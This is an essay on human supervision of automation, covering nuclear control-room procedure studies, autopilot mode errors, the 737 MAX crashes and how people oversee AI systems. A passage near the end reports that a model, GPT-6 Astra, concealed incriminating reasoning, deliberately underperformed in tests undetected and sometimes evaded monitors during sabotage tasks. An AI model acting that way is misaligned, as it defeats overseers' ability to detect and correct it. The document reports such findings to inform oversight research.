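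How the researchers scored the crews also matters. *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) reanalysed two of the accidents from the American study. In one, reactor water leaked in two places. The procedures did not require the crew to look for the leaks, but the researchers thought that doing so was the best course. An expert scored each crew from one to five on three tasks.

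| Crew | Went outside the procedure to find the leaks | Identifying the first leak | Identifying the second leak | Cooling the plant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To a limited extent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | Yes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | No | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | No | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | Yes | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Two of the three scores were for finding leaks, so crews that did not look for them were bound to score badly. Crew 3 stayed within the procedure and still cooled the plant as well as any other crew, while crew 5 searched for the leaks and did worst at cooling. Crew 5 had added to its workload by trying to repeat one procedure while starting another. Crew 2 shows that a team can search for leaks without neglecting the cooling, and it was the only crew to refill the tank that supplied the emergency water.

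Crew 5 had the highest score in the other accident, in which tubes leaked in two steam generators. It kept both possibilities open and asked for more evidence, while three of the five crews acted as if only one generator were leaking at a time. Some changed their minds about which one was leaking without considering that both might be. Andersen and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and suspect that the procedures made it worse. Every crew tried at first to get local samples from the steam generators, but all except one gave up after starting the emergency procedures, which did not require a diagnosis. The crews were working on a simulator of a Swedish plant, so some of their mistakes may also have come from expecting it to behave like their own plant.

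A second opinion in the control room does not always correct such mistakes. After Three Mile Island, American plants added a shift technical advisor, partly to give the crew an independent view. On crew 4, the advisor and another operator repeatedly suggested checking the second steam generator, but the supervisor disagreed and did not act on the suggestion. Massaiu says these advisors often end up helping the crew follow the procedures instead of questioning them.

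Departing from a procedure may be dangerous partly because operators do it half-heartedly. *Naturalistic decision making in process control* (Massaiu, 2018) describes crews who begin to reason about a problem but go back to reading the steps literally before they have understood it. Massaiu and a colleague examined 74 decisions by four crews. Crews that moved to a wrong procedure were almost always in this state, at a point where the instructions were vague. The sample was small, and Massaiu had picked these crews because they had the most difficulties.

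The term "extra-procedural action" covers very different kinds of action. Massaiu lists 13 in the American leak scenario. Six involve only looking or discussing, such as studying a plant diagram or sending someone to inspect a room. The other seven involve operating valves, mostly to stop the leak. None is like the departures at Tokaimura and Chernobyl, where people removed a safeguard to finish a job. The simulator evidence therefore supports gathering extra information and trying to contain a fault much more than it supports abandoning a protective step.

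### An experiment with random assignment

In *Experimental Study on the Effect of a Procedure Under Unexpected Situations* (2019), Makoto Takahashi, Karikawa and colleagues at Tohoku University in Japan assigned 40 students to groups at random, which avoided the problem of weak crews choosing to follow procedures strictly. The students ran a simulated power grid with wind, solar, a battery and a fuel cell. They had to keep the voltage near 67 kilovolts and find time to inspect each power source. If the voltage strayed too far for too long, there was a blackout.

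Everyone received a basic manual on how the system worked. Half also received a procedure for restoring the voltage and scheduling the inspections. They were told to follow it strictly, and an experimenter warned them if they did not. Both groups practised until they could get through five days containing different faults without a blackout. The researchers then tested them on normal days, on days with the faults they had practised, and on four days with new faults that the procedure could not solve.

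The procedure group had significantly more blackouts on the new faults. It had fewer on the practised faults, although that difference could more easily have been due to chance (p = 0.081). The groups did not differ significantly on normal days. The procedure group also reported more time pressure with the new faults, and Takahashi and colleagues suggest that its members tried the procedure first and had too little time left to improvise.

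The group without the procedure kept the voltage steadier in all three conditions. Its members could correct small changes at once, whereas the procedure called for action only after the voltage crossed a threshold. The procedure group's results varied less on normal days and with practised faults, a benefit that supporters of fixed steps claim.

This is better evidence that strict adherence can cause poor performance in unfamiliar situations, but the participants were students with an hour or two of practice, not licensed operators. The groups also differed in several ways at once. One had a procedure and orders to obey it, while the other had spent all its training working things out for itself. A third group, with the procedure but permission to depart from it, would have shown whether the steps or the orders caused the poor performance. Explaining the reasons for the steps may help. In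 an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, people whose procedure gave those reasons coped better with unexpected situations than people who had only the steps.

### A study that could settle the question

Whether operators should follow procedures strictly depends partly on how often the procedures do not fit. Suppose strict adherence prevents one bad outcome in every 100 emergencies that the procedures cover, but causes 20 in every 100 that they do not cover. It then prevents more bad outcomes than it causes if fewer than one in 21 emergencies, or just under 5%, fall outside the procedures.

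Massaiu cites reviews in which most significant events at nuclear plants involved conditions that the crews or the procedures did not anticipate. But, like the crash studies that Dekker criticised, these reviews may leave out cases in which the procedures worked as intended. To estimate how often emergencies involve unanticipated conditions, researchers would need a record of all emergencies above a fixed threshold, such as every automatic shutdown with a further fault.

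With that estimate, they could test licensed crews on a fair sample of emergencies. The Halden and Westinghouse researchers mostly wrote accidents to defeat the procedures, which is a good way to find out what happens when they fail but a poor way to choose a policy. A fairer test would include:

- ordinary emergencies that the procedures cover
- exceptions taken from real events, such as Palo Verde
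- deceptive cases in which the procedure looks wrong but is right

The deceptive cases matter most for judging whether strict adherence is good enough. Supporters of strict adherence fear that a confident crew will abandon a sound procedure, and a study cannot measure that risk if departing from the procedure is usually the right answer.

Researchers would randomly assign crews either to follow the steps strictly or to depart from them when the crew could state a reason. Half of each group would get extra training in the engineering behind the accidents. This would test the claim that departures fail for lack of knowledge, and show whether extra knowledge helps crews who stay within the steps. The exercises should last several hours because the Halden crews found the procedures harder to apply later in an accident, and regular training tends to stop after about an hour. Judges who did not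 know the crew's instructions would score what happened to the plant, including fuel temperature and any release of radioactivity, and would give no marks for searching in itself.

The researchers would need about 200 runs under each policy, or more if each crew contributed several runs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 20% to 10%. The Halden studies had only 25 crews. But plants already send operators back to the simulator for regular training, which is how Roth and colleagues found their crews, so a group of utilities could collect enough runs over a few years.

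## Supervising automation in aircraft and plants

On an airliner or in an automated chemical plant, computers now do most of the operating. The person is often a *supervisor*, who watches the automated system and can step in. If the landlord replaces the tenant's boiler with one that relights itself, the tenant will need her card only when the automatic relighting fails. By then she may not have touched the boiler for three years.

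### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the human part of the work harder. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate every task they can specify in advance. This leaves operators with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including handling abnormal conditions that nobody foresaw.

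Operators who only supervise automation also lose the practice they need to take over by hand. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, and the output moves smoothly. An inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Someone who has only watched for a few years may have become inexperienced again. If she takes over and the output swings, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged the controls. She probably took over because something was wrong, so she needs more skill than usual despite being out of practice.

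A supervisor's understanding of the process also fades. Bainbridge held that people develop useful knowledge of a process by applying what they know and seeing the results, and that they remember little of what they learn only in a classroom. She thought the first automated plants relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would not have. Supervisors also lack a feel for the plant's current state. Manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get this feel, but a supervisor may have to act at once.

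Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making supervisors keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a fault for as long as the system can compensate for it. And if the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, a person can hardly check those decisions as they happen.

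Bainbridge concluded that because procedures cannot cover every possibility, it is ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. She also concluded that supervisors of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

This argument rested on reasoning and scattered evidence, and it does not show that automation makes a plant less safe. Suppose operators working by hand mishandle five of a plant's 100 disturbances each year. Suppose also that once the plant is automated, the system handles 98 correctly and the supervisors, badly out of practice, mishandle one of the other two. The supervisors are ten times as likely as the manual operators to mishandle a disturbance that reaches them, but the plant has one failure a year instead of five.

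### Does controlling a system teach people to watch it?

If people learn about a system by controlling it, former operators should notice its faults sooner than people who have only watched it. Kessel and Wickens tested this at the University of Illinois in the late 1970s, in *The Internal Model*. Either the participant or an autopilot steered a cursor to follow a moving target on a screen. Occasionally the computer changed how the cursor responded, which made it harder to control. Participants pulled a trigger when they noticed the change.

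Three groups took part for six days each. Two switched between controlling and watching after the third day, and the other watched throughout.

| Days 1 to 3 | Days 4 to 6 | Performance on days 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Watched | Better than people watching for the first time |
| Watched | Controlled | Ahead of new controllers at first, level with them a day later |
| Watched | Watched | No better than before |

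People controlling the cursor detected changes faster and more accurately than people watching it. Those who moved from controlling to watching kept some of this advantage. Familiarity with the laboratory probably does not explain this, since the third group did not get better at watching after three days of it. The abstract of *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), a later journal paper, reports the same result for 18 participants.

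The result supports Bainbridge's claim that practice builds a more useful mental model than watching does. But each group had only about six people. They also started watching soon after they stopped controlling, so the experiment could not show how much of the advantage would remain after three years.

Kessel and Wickens thought that controllers detected faults better than watchers because they could feel the change through the stick. Gawron (2019) reports in the review *Is Something Wrong?* that they tested this idea with a stick that offered no resistance, and people detected faults just as well. Controllers may instead learn from seeing the effects of their own movements, which watchers cannot do.

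Gawron also describes an experiment with the opposite result. In 1977 Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots make simulated landings in zero visibility, with the autopilot controlling all, part or none of the flight path. The pilots detected failures faster in whatever the autopilot was controlling, and missed failures only in what they were flying by hand. The engineer William Rouse suggested that controlling a system helps people notice faults if it gives them useful clues and leaves them enough attention to use those clues. This may reconcile the two findings, because following a cursor meets both conditions, while landing in zero visibility takes most of a pilot's attention.

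Whether pilots notice an autopilot failure also depends on the kind of failure. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron reviews, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped correcting the aircraft, but only five of 216 in which it slowly steered off course. An autopilot that has stopped making corrections looks much like a working one when the aircraft needs no correction.

### Pilots and the flight management system

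The flight management system is a group of computers that can fly an airliner along a programmed route from shortly after take-off to landing. Pilots type the route and target speeds and altitudes on a keyboard, or set simpler targets with knobs on a panel. They also choose among many *modes*, settings that determine what the automation controls and how. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how well pilots understood this system on the Boeing 737-300.

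They first surveyed 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Because the response rate was low, pilots with complaints may be overrepresented. In one alarming incident that pilots reported, a crew levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 without changing the cruising altitude in the computer. When it was time to descend, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. The pilots worked out why and started the descent themselves, and the computer then took them down at 6,000 feet a minute to catch up with its planned path.

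Sarter also watched ten crews training for this aircraft. They soon learned the "recipes" for standard tasks. But even in the last sessions, many could not say how the parts of the system worked together, and they had trouble with new or complicated tasks.

In the third study, 20 pilots flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline, and six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods built the flight around problems from the first two studies and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, but more than 14 had trouble with each of seven other tasks.

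One was abandoning a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward to take-off power. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it when they described what they would do. Of the four who did, one included the step because he believed it was standard procedure, and he did not know what would happen otherwise. Memorising the step would have protected him as well as understanding the throttle would have protected the other three. Another three pilots knew how the throttle behaved during take-off but did not apply that knowledge to stopping. Sarter and Woods call this "inert knowledge". It resembles the result of the sugar factory experiments, in which instruction improved people's answers but not their control.

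The pilots also had to leave the automatic approach mode after the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams that guide it to the runway. A controller might ask for this to avoid a collision. Of the 20 pilots, three knew all three ways of doing it, three knew two, seven knew none, and seven named at least one way that worked and at least one that did not. When the signal for the descent path failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although its symbols had disappeared from the display they were looking at.

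Pilots can miss such gaps in ordinary flying because they can stick to a few methods they know well and go back to the knobs when the keyboard unit becomes confusing. The situations that would expose a gap are rare, and the displays give pilots little help in working out what the automation is doing. Some pilots discovered their gaps only in the simulator. "I never knew that I did not know this," said one. People who overrate their understanding of zips discover it when asked to explain how a zip works, but few airlines would have asked this pilot to explain how the automation works.

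Sarter and Woods designed the flight to expose weaknesses, so their figures do not show how often pilots get into trouble. Some of the questions, such as the exact altitude at which a mode becomes available, may matter little in practice. The study is good evidence that competent pilots have gaps in their mental models, but it did not test whether filling those gaps would make flights safer.

### A mode error near Bangalore

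A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode of an automated system but is taken while the system is in another. Sarter and Woods give the example of a cockpit display that shows either a rate of descent or an angle of descent, depending on the mode. The figures for 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees look almost the same. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft descending at 2.5 degrees loses about 660 feet a minute. A pilot who enters the angle while the display is set to the rate will therefore descend nearly four times as fast as intended.

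Their main case is an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in February 1990. A pilot could turn a knob to select a lower altitude and then pull it to start an "open descent". In this mode, the engines go to idle and the automation maintains speed by lowering the nose, ignoring any altitude limits programmed into the route. Open descent could also start without a pull. When the aircraft came within 200 feet of its target altitude, the automation switched to a mode for levelling off, and if the pilot turned the knob to a lower altitude during that time, open descent began.

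According to Sarter and Woods, this is what happened at Bangalore. The aircraft lost height too quickly with its engines idling, and the crew realised this only ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover. Judging from what the aircraft did, the pilot probably did not know it was so close to its earlier target, so he had no reason to expect the knob to change the mode or to check whether it had.

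Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* holds that pilots need to know how the automation gets its information, what it controls and what targets it is pursuing, but not the engineering details. They also have to keep that knowledge up to date throughout the flight. At Bangalore, a pilot who knew every way the aircraft could enter open descent would still have had to notice that he was within 200 feet of the target altitude. A fixed step, such as reading the mode display aloud after every turn of the knob, could have helped.

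### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, a system that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had expected an existing procedure to protect pilots who had never heard of the system.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose was high relative to the oncoming air, the engines produced extra lift, and the control column became lighter to pull than the certification rules allowed. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS worked only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, and it relied on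 a single sensor to measure the angle of the oncoming air.

MCAS could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. The pilots could stop it and reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control columns. But MCAS started again if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they let go, and the sensor was wrong on both flights.

Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS because it expected the system to act only in rare conditions that airline pilots would hardly ever meet, and regarded it as part of how the aircraft handled. Another reason was that crews already had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which ends with switching off the stabilizer's electric motor. That works whatever is driving the motor, so crews would not need to diagnose the cause. The nuclear industry's symptom-based procedures also let operators respond without first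 diagnosing the cause.

Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for the MAX, according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 final report. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS.

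The procedure's entry condition did not describe well what the crews saw.

| What the procedure led pilots to expect | What they met |
|---|---|
| The stabilizer moves continuously without a command | It moved for up to nine seconds, stopped, and later moved again |
| The turning trim wheel in the cockpit reveals the fault | Another automatic system also turns this wheel in normal flight |
| The stabilizer is the main problem | The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed |

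The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this mismatch in a September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it with the column and trim switches, and use the runaway procedure if necessary. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. Boeing had tested unwanted MCAS movements in a simulator, but without the faulty sensor and the other warnings it would set off. The NTSB found that the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and it asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider the effect of several simultaneous alerts. Casner's 747 pilots had similarly struggled when familiar emergencies differed from the ones they had practised.

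Still, the procedure could work. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, flew the same aircraft with the same fault. After several unwanted movements they switched off the motor, and they reached Jakarta by turning the trim wheel by hand. Indonesia's investigators found that this crew's written report mentioned the disagreeing instruments but not the shaking column or the runaway procedure. On the next flight, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without switching off the motor, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively and also left the motor on.

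After that crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements and directed them to the runaway procedure. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but their engines were still near take-off power and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. The electric trim then came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down one last time before the crash.

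Investigators disagreed about how much responsibility the Ethiopian crew bore. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures they had. Boeing's bulletin included a note that pilots could relieve the force on the column with electric trim before switching off the motor. This step was essential at high speed, but it was presented as an option, and the crew was coping with a shaking column and several alarms.

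I think the MAX is strong evidence against leaving pilots unaware of a powerful automatic system, but weaker evidence against relying on procedures. Pilots could have learned from a few sentences that MCAS relied on one sensor, moved the stabilizer, paused when they trimmed and started again five seconds later. That would have connected the stall warning with the falling nose and given them a reason to trim the aircraft before switching off the motor. I am less certain that they would have remembered it in time, given that pilots who knew about the automatic throttle forgot to disconnect it.

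When the FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, it required both checklists revised by Boeing and simulator training for pilots that included MCAS. MCAS itself had also changed. It now compares two angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high.

### Practice for people who mostly watch

Bainbridge suggested letting supervisors control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impossible. She wanted simulators to teach general strategies as well as fixed responses, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

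The FAA's 2022 advisory circular on flightpath management similarly recommends that airlines train pilots in flying by hand, managing the automation and monitoring the flight, and that they give pilots opportunities to fly by hand on ordinary trips when conditions are suitable. Hand flying maintains the skills pilots need when they disconnect the autopilot. It is less likely to reveal gaps in their knowledge of the automation, because that automation is switched off.

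To address those gaps, Sarter and Woods proposed that pilots continue training after they start flying the aircraft. Pilots would try out rarely used modes in a simulator, practise moving between modes and go over surprises that they or their colleagues had encountered. They would also learn how the whole system fits together, in addition to the recipes for operating it.

Automation can also be designed to keep people in practice. Gawron describes an experiment in which 30 maritime students dealt with faults in a ship's systems. Some had a computer that diagnosed the fault by itself, while others had to enter readings from the affected systems before it gave the same advice. The students with the fully automatic version took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed both aids, those who had entered the readings worked through the problems more methodically. Designers of AI systems,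 whose users may lose skills in the same way, could likewise have users do part of the work.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design. It argues that specialists in these fields tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to remove or control, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. The Lion Air crew who reached Jakarta are a good example, because the runaway procedure worked only after they applied it to a fault that its entry condition did not describe.

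## What a supervisor can understand about an AI system

Boeing could have told pilots what they needed to know about MCAS in a few sentences, because its engineers had decided what the system would do. Nobody can describe a *large language model*, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, in the same way. It produces text a fragment at a time by running everything written so far through a calculation involving billions of numbers. A training process, rather than the developers, set those numbers, adjusting them little by little until the output was more often what the developers wanted. The developers can explain that process in detail, but only part of how the finished model gets from a particular question to a particular answer.

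Suppose the landlord now has so many tenants that he uses an AI assistant to read their messages and decide which boiler faults need an engineer the same day. He supervises it, but he can't open it up to see how it works, as the neighbour did with the boiler. He can still form a mental model of its behaviour by learning which messages it gets wrong. He can also read the reasons it gives for its decisions, or rely on what researchers discover about how it works inside.

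### Knowing where it goes wrong

A supervisor can model an AI system's behaviour without knowing how it works inside. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes a simple version of such a model as a function *m*: *x* → {T, F}, which marks each input *x* as one the person does or does not trust the AI to handle correctly. A perfect model would match the AI's *error boundary*, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong, but users learn only a rough version from limited experience.

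Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn when an AI fails, using a game in which players checked objects from an imaginary factory for defects. The AI recommended an answer each time, and players could accept it or take longer to work out the answer themselves. Players learned more easily which objects the AI got wrong when those objects were simple to describe and when the AI got them wrong every time rather than only sometimes.

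The researchers also replaced the AI partway through with a more accurate one. When the new version made mistakes on inputs that players had learned to trust it with, the players and the AI together did worse than before. Suppose the landlord has noticed that his assistant misjudges messages with photos, so he reads those himself. If the developer updates the assistant, it could start misjudging messages that he has learned not to check.

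| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Messages it judges correctly | 80 | 90 |
| Messages it gets wrong | All 20 with a photo | 10 of the 80 without a photo |
| Messages the landlord reads himself | The 20 with a photo | The same 20 |
| Wrong decisions that nobody corrects | 0 | 10 |

The assistant now makes half as many mistakes, but if the landlord makes none of his own, ten tenants a week get the wrong decision where none did before. The new version correctly judges 70 of the 80 messages that the old one got right, or 87.5%. A developer could publish this percentage alongside the accuracy so that customers know how far they can still rely on what they learned about the old version.

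These experiments are seven years old, and the researchers chose the AI's error boundary. A language model's error boundary may be impossible to describe briefly. The model may also answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, and the players in Bansal and colleagues' experiments found that kind of unreliability hard to learn.

Recent medical research suggests that general knowledge of AI is no substitute for knowing this boundary. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy. In another trial, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians using it may have rejected its good answers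 or asked it unhelpful questions.

Some errors are also invisible to anyone who sees one case at a time. Sánchez describes a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scored 0.63 in an outside test, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and routine use had not revealed how badly its predictions had drifted. A doctor at the bedside can notice an absurd prediction, but she would need many patients' records to notice that the system was little better than guessing.

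One remedy is for the AI to report how likely it is to be right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support. On a visual reasoning task, most of the improvement came from just seeing the AI's answer, and the additional formats did not differ significantly. People who saw probabilities were the most accurate and recovered from the most errors, but this could be due to chance. A calculated policy that let the AI decide certain cases alone did better still. This gives some support to following fixed procedures, because although somebody has to measure where the AI is reliable, the person applying the resulting rule doesn't need to have learned it from experience.

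A general warning may help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings made people less likely to acquire an AI's bias. But if warned only that the assistant sometimes makes mistakes, the landlord still would not know which messages to read.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Designers often try to help supervisors by having the AI explain each decision. The landlord's assistant might highlight the words that most affected a decision, or add a sentence giving the reasons for it.

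Explaining an AI's advice appears to improve people's performance only slightly on average. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of earlier experiments. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) People performed better with AI advice and an explanation than with no help, but only slightly better than with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even the small average may be an overestimate.

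Reviews that compare people using AI with people working alone can look more encouraging, but this comparison is weak evidence of how well people supervise. If the landlord judges 80 messages in 100 correctly and his assistant judges 90, he can get ten more right by accepting everything it suggests, without catching a single mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 76 of 87 such comparisons were positive, and that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

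Explanations can help even when the AI is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* tested people without medical training on radiology reports. Explanations reduced their errors whether the AI's recommendation was correct or incorrect, apparently because they prompted people to check their own thinking. In other experiments, explanations did not reduce overreliance on AI, and the paper on warnings calls the research on explanations mixed.

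Part of the difference may be whether an explanation gives people something to check. Suppose the assistant marks a message as not urgent and quotes the tenant's remark that the radiators are slow to warm up. The landlord can find that remark in the message and see whether the next sentence mentions a smell of gas. If the assistant instead explains only why slow radiators are rarely urgent, he learns nothing about this message. If the decision is wrong, whatever caused the error may also have shaped the explanation. Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, which counts somewhat against this idea, although the types compared may not have differed in how easily people could check them.

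### Reading the stated reasoning

Many recent language models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A supervisor can use this text to check step by step how the system reached its answer only if she can find mistakes in it and the text reflects what produced the answer.

People find it hard to check a model's chain of thought for errors. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), users who tried complained that the chains were long, repetitive and badly organised, and they lost track of the reasoning when a model corrected itself or branched off. Some users examined the initial plan, others the key assumptions, and others passages where the model repeated itself.

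Agreeing with an AI's answer can also make people less critical of its reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of thought containing deliberate errors. Whether they agreed with the model's answer influenced their trust more than anything else did, even when the reasoning was flawed, and those who agreed more caught fewer errors. A supervisor who shares the AI's mistaken view is therefore less likely to catch the mistake by reading its reasoning.

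People also don't seem to know which layout helps them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared several in a study of 50 people. One layout, called Least-to-Most, breaks a problem into smaller ones and solves them in order. It got the most votes for supporting critical evaluation (16 of 50) and for making errors easy to locate (13 of 50). But people most often reported errors in correct reasoning when they used the layouts they rated best for checking. Plain step-by-step text, the least structured layout, did best overall. People may overestimate how well they can check a tidy layout, much as they can overestimate how well they understand a zip.

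A supervisor who carefully reads a model's written reasoning may still learn little if it is a poor guide to how the model calculated its answer. For *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on school mathematics problems, where they could check both the reasoning and the answer. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid reasoning nearly always went together, but on the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. The researchers then shuffled a tenth of the tokens (the fragments that make up the text) in part of the reasoning in the training examples. Models trained on these examples were almost as accurate as the earlier ones, but none of their written reasoning passed the check.

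The experiment did not test whether the text was a faithful record of the calculation, and a model might do useful work internally while writing nonsense. The models were also trained for the experiment and may not behave like large commercial ones. Still, the result suggests a risk for anyone who learns to trust a system's reasoning on routine cases. Months of sensible reasoning about cold radiators would not show the landlord that the reasoning will be sound when a tenant reports something strange, which is when he would most want to rely on it.

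Developers also use the chain of thought to look for misbehaviour. How well this works depends on the model's *monitorability*, meaning how easily someone who reads its reasoning can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

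These findings came mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. In OpenAI's broader tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But if those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. Astra is a little like the landlord's updated assistant, because OpenAI reports better behaviour overall while a method that supervisors relied on works less well. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of checking models beyond reading their reasoning.

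Supervisors may be able to see less of how later models reason. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model can process the same text repeatedly before it writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

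### Looking inside the model

Researchers in *interpretability* study the numbers inside a model. They can find patterns of activity that accompany an idea, such as a particular city, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One route estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Such work can show a developer that a model's explanation of its answer is wrong. But tracing even one answer takes expert effort and captures only part of the calculation.

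The landlord gets very little of this directly. Customers of a commercial AI service normally cannot see its internal activity, and he would not know how to read it. He benefits only if the developer uses what it learns to fix a fault, or perhaps to build an alarm that sounds when a suspicious pattern appears. Such an alarm would be a substitute indicator, like the lamp that showed whether the pump had power, so somebody would have to test whether the pattern still accompanies the misbehaviour in situations unlike those where researchers found it.

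### Learning to program with an AI assistant

A supervisor's knowledge of the work may matter more than her knowledge of the AI. The landlord can correct his assistant because he knows which boiler faults are dangerous. If he stops reading messages, he may gradually lose that knowledge, as Bainbridge argued of people who supervise automated plants. A new employee who relies on the assistant from the start might never gain it.

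Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this second problem with 52 programmers, mostly freelance or professional. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web, and had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. All the programmers then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, on reading code and on finding faults in it.

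The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without scored 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could easily have been chance. Everyone in that group completed the second program, while four of the 26 people working without AI ran out of time.

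The scores differed most on questions about finding faults, a skill that people need when they check an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The typical person without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical person with AI. Some of these errors forced people to learn how Trio worked. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so the benefit of working without AI probably did not come from spending more time typing.

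People also used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped 24 participants by what they did.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
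| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

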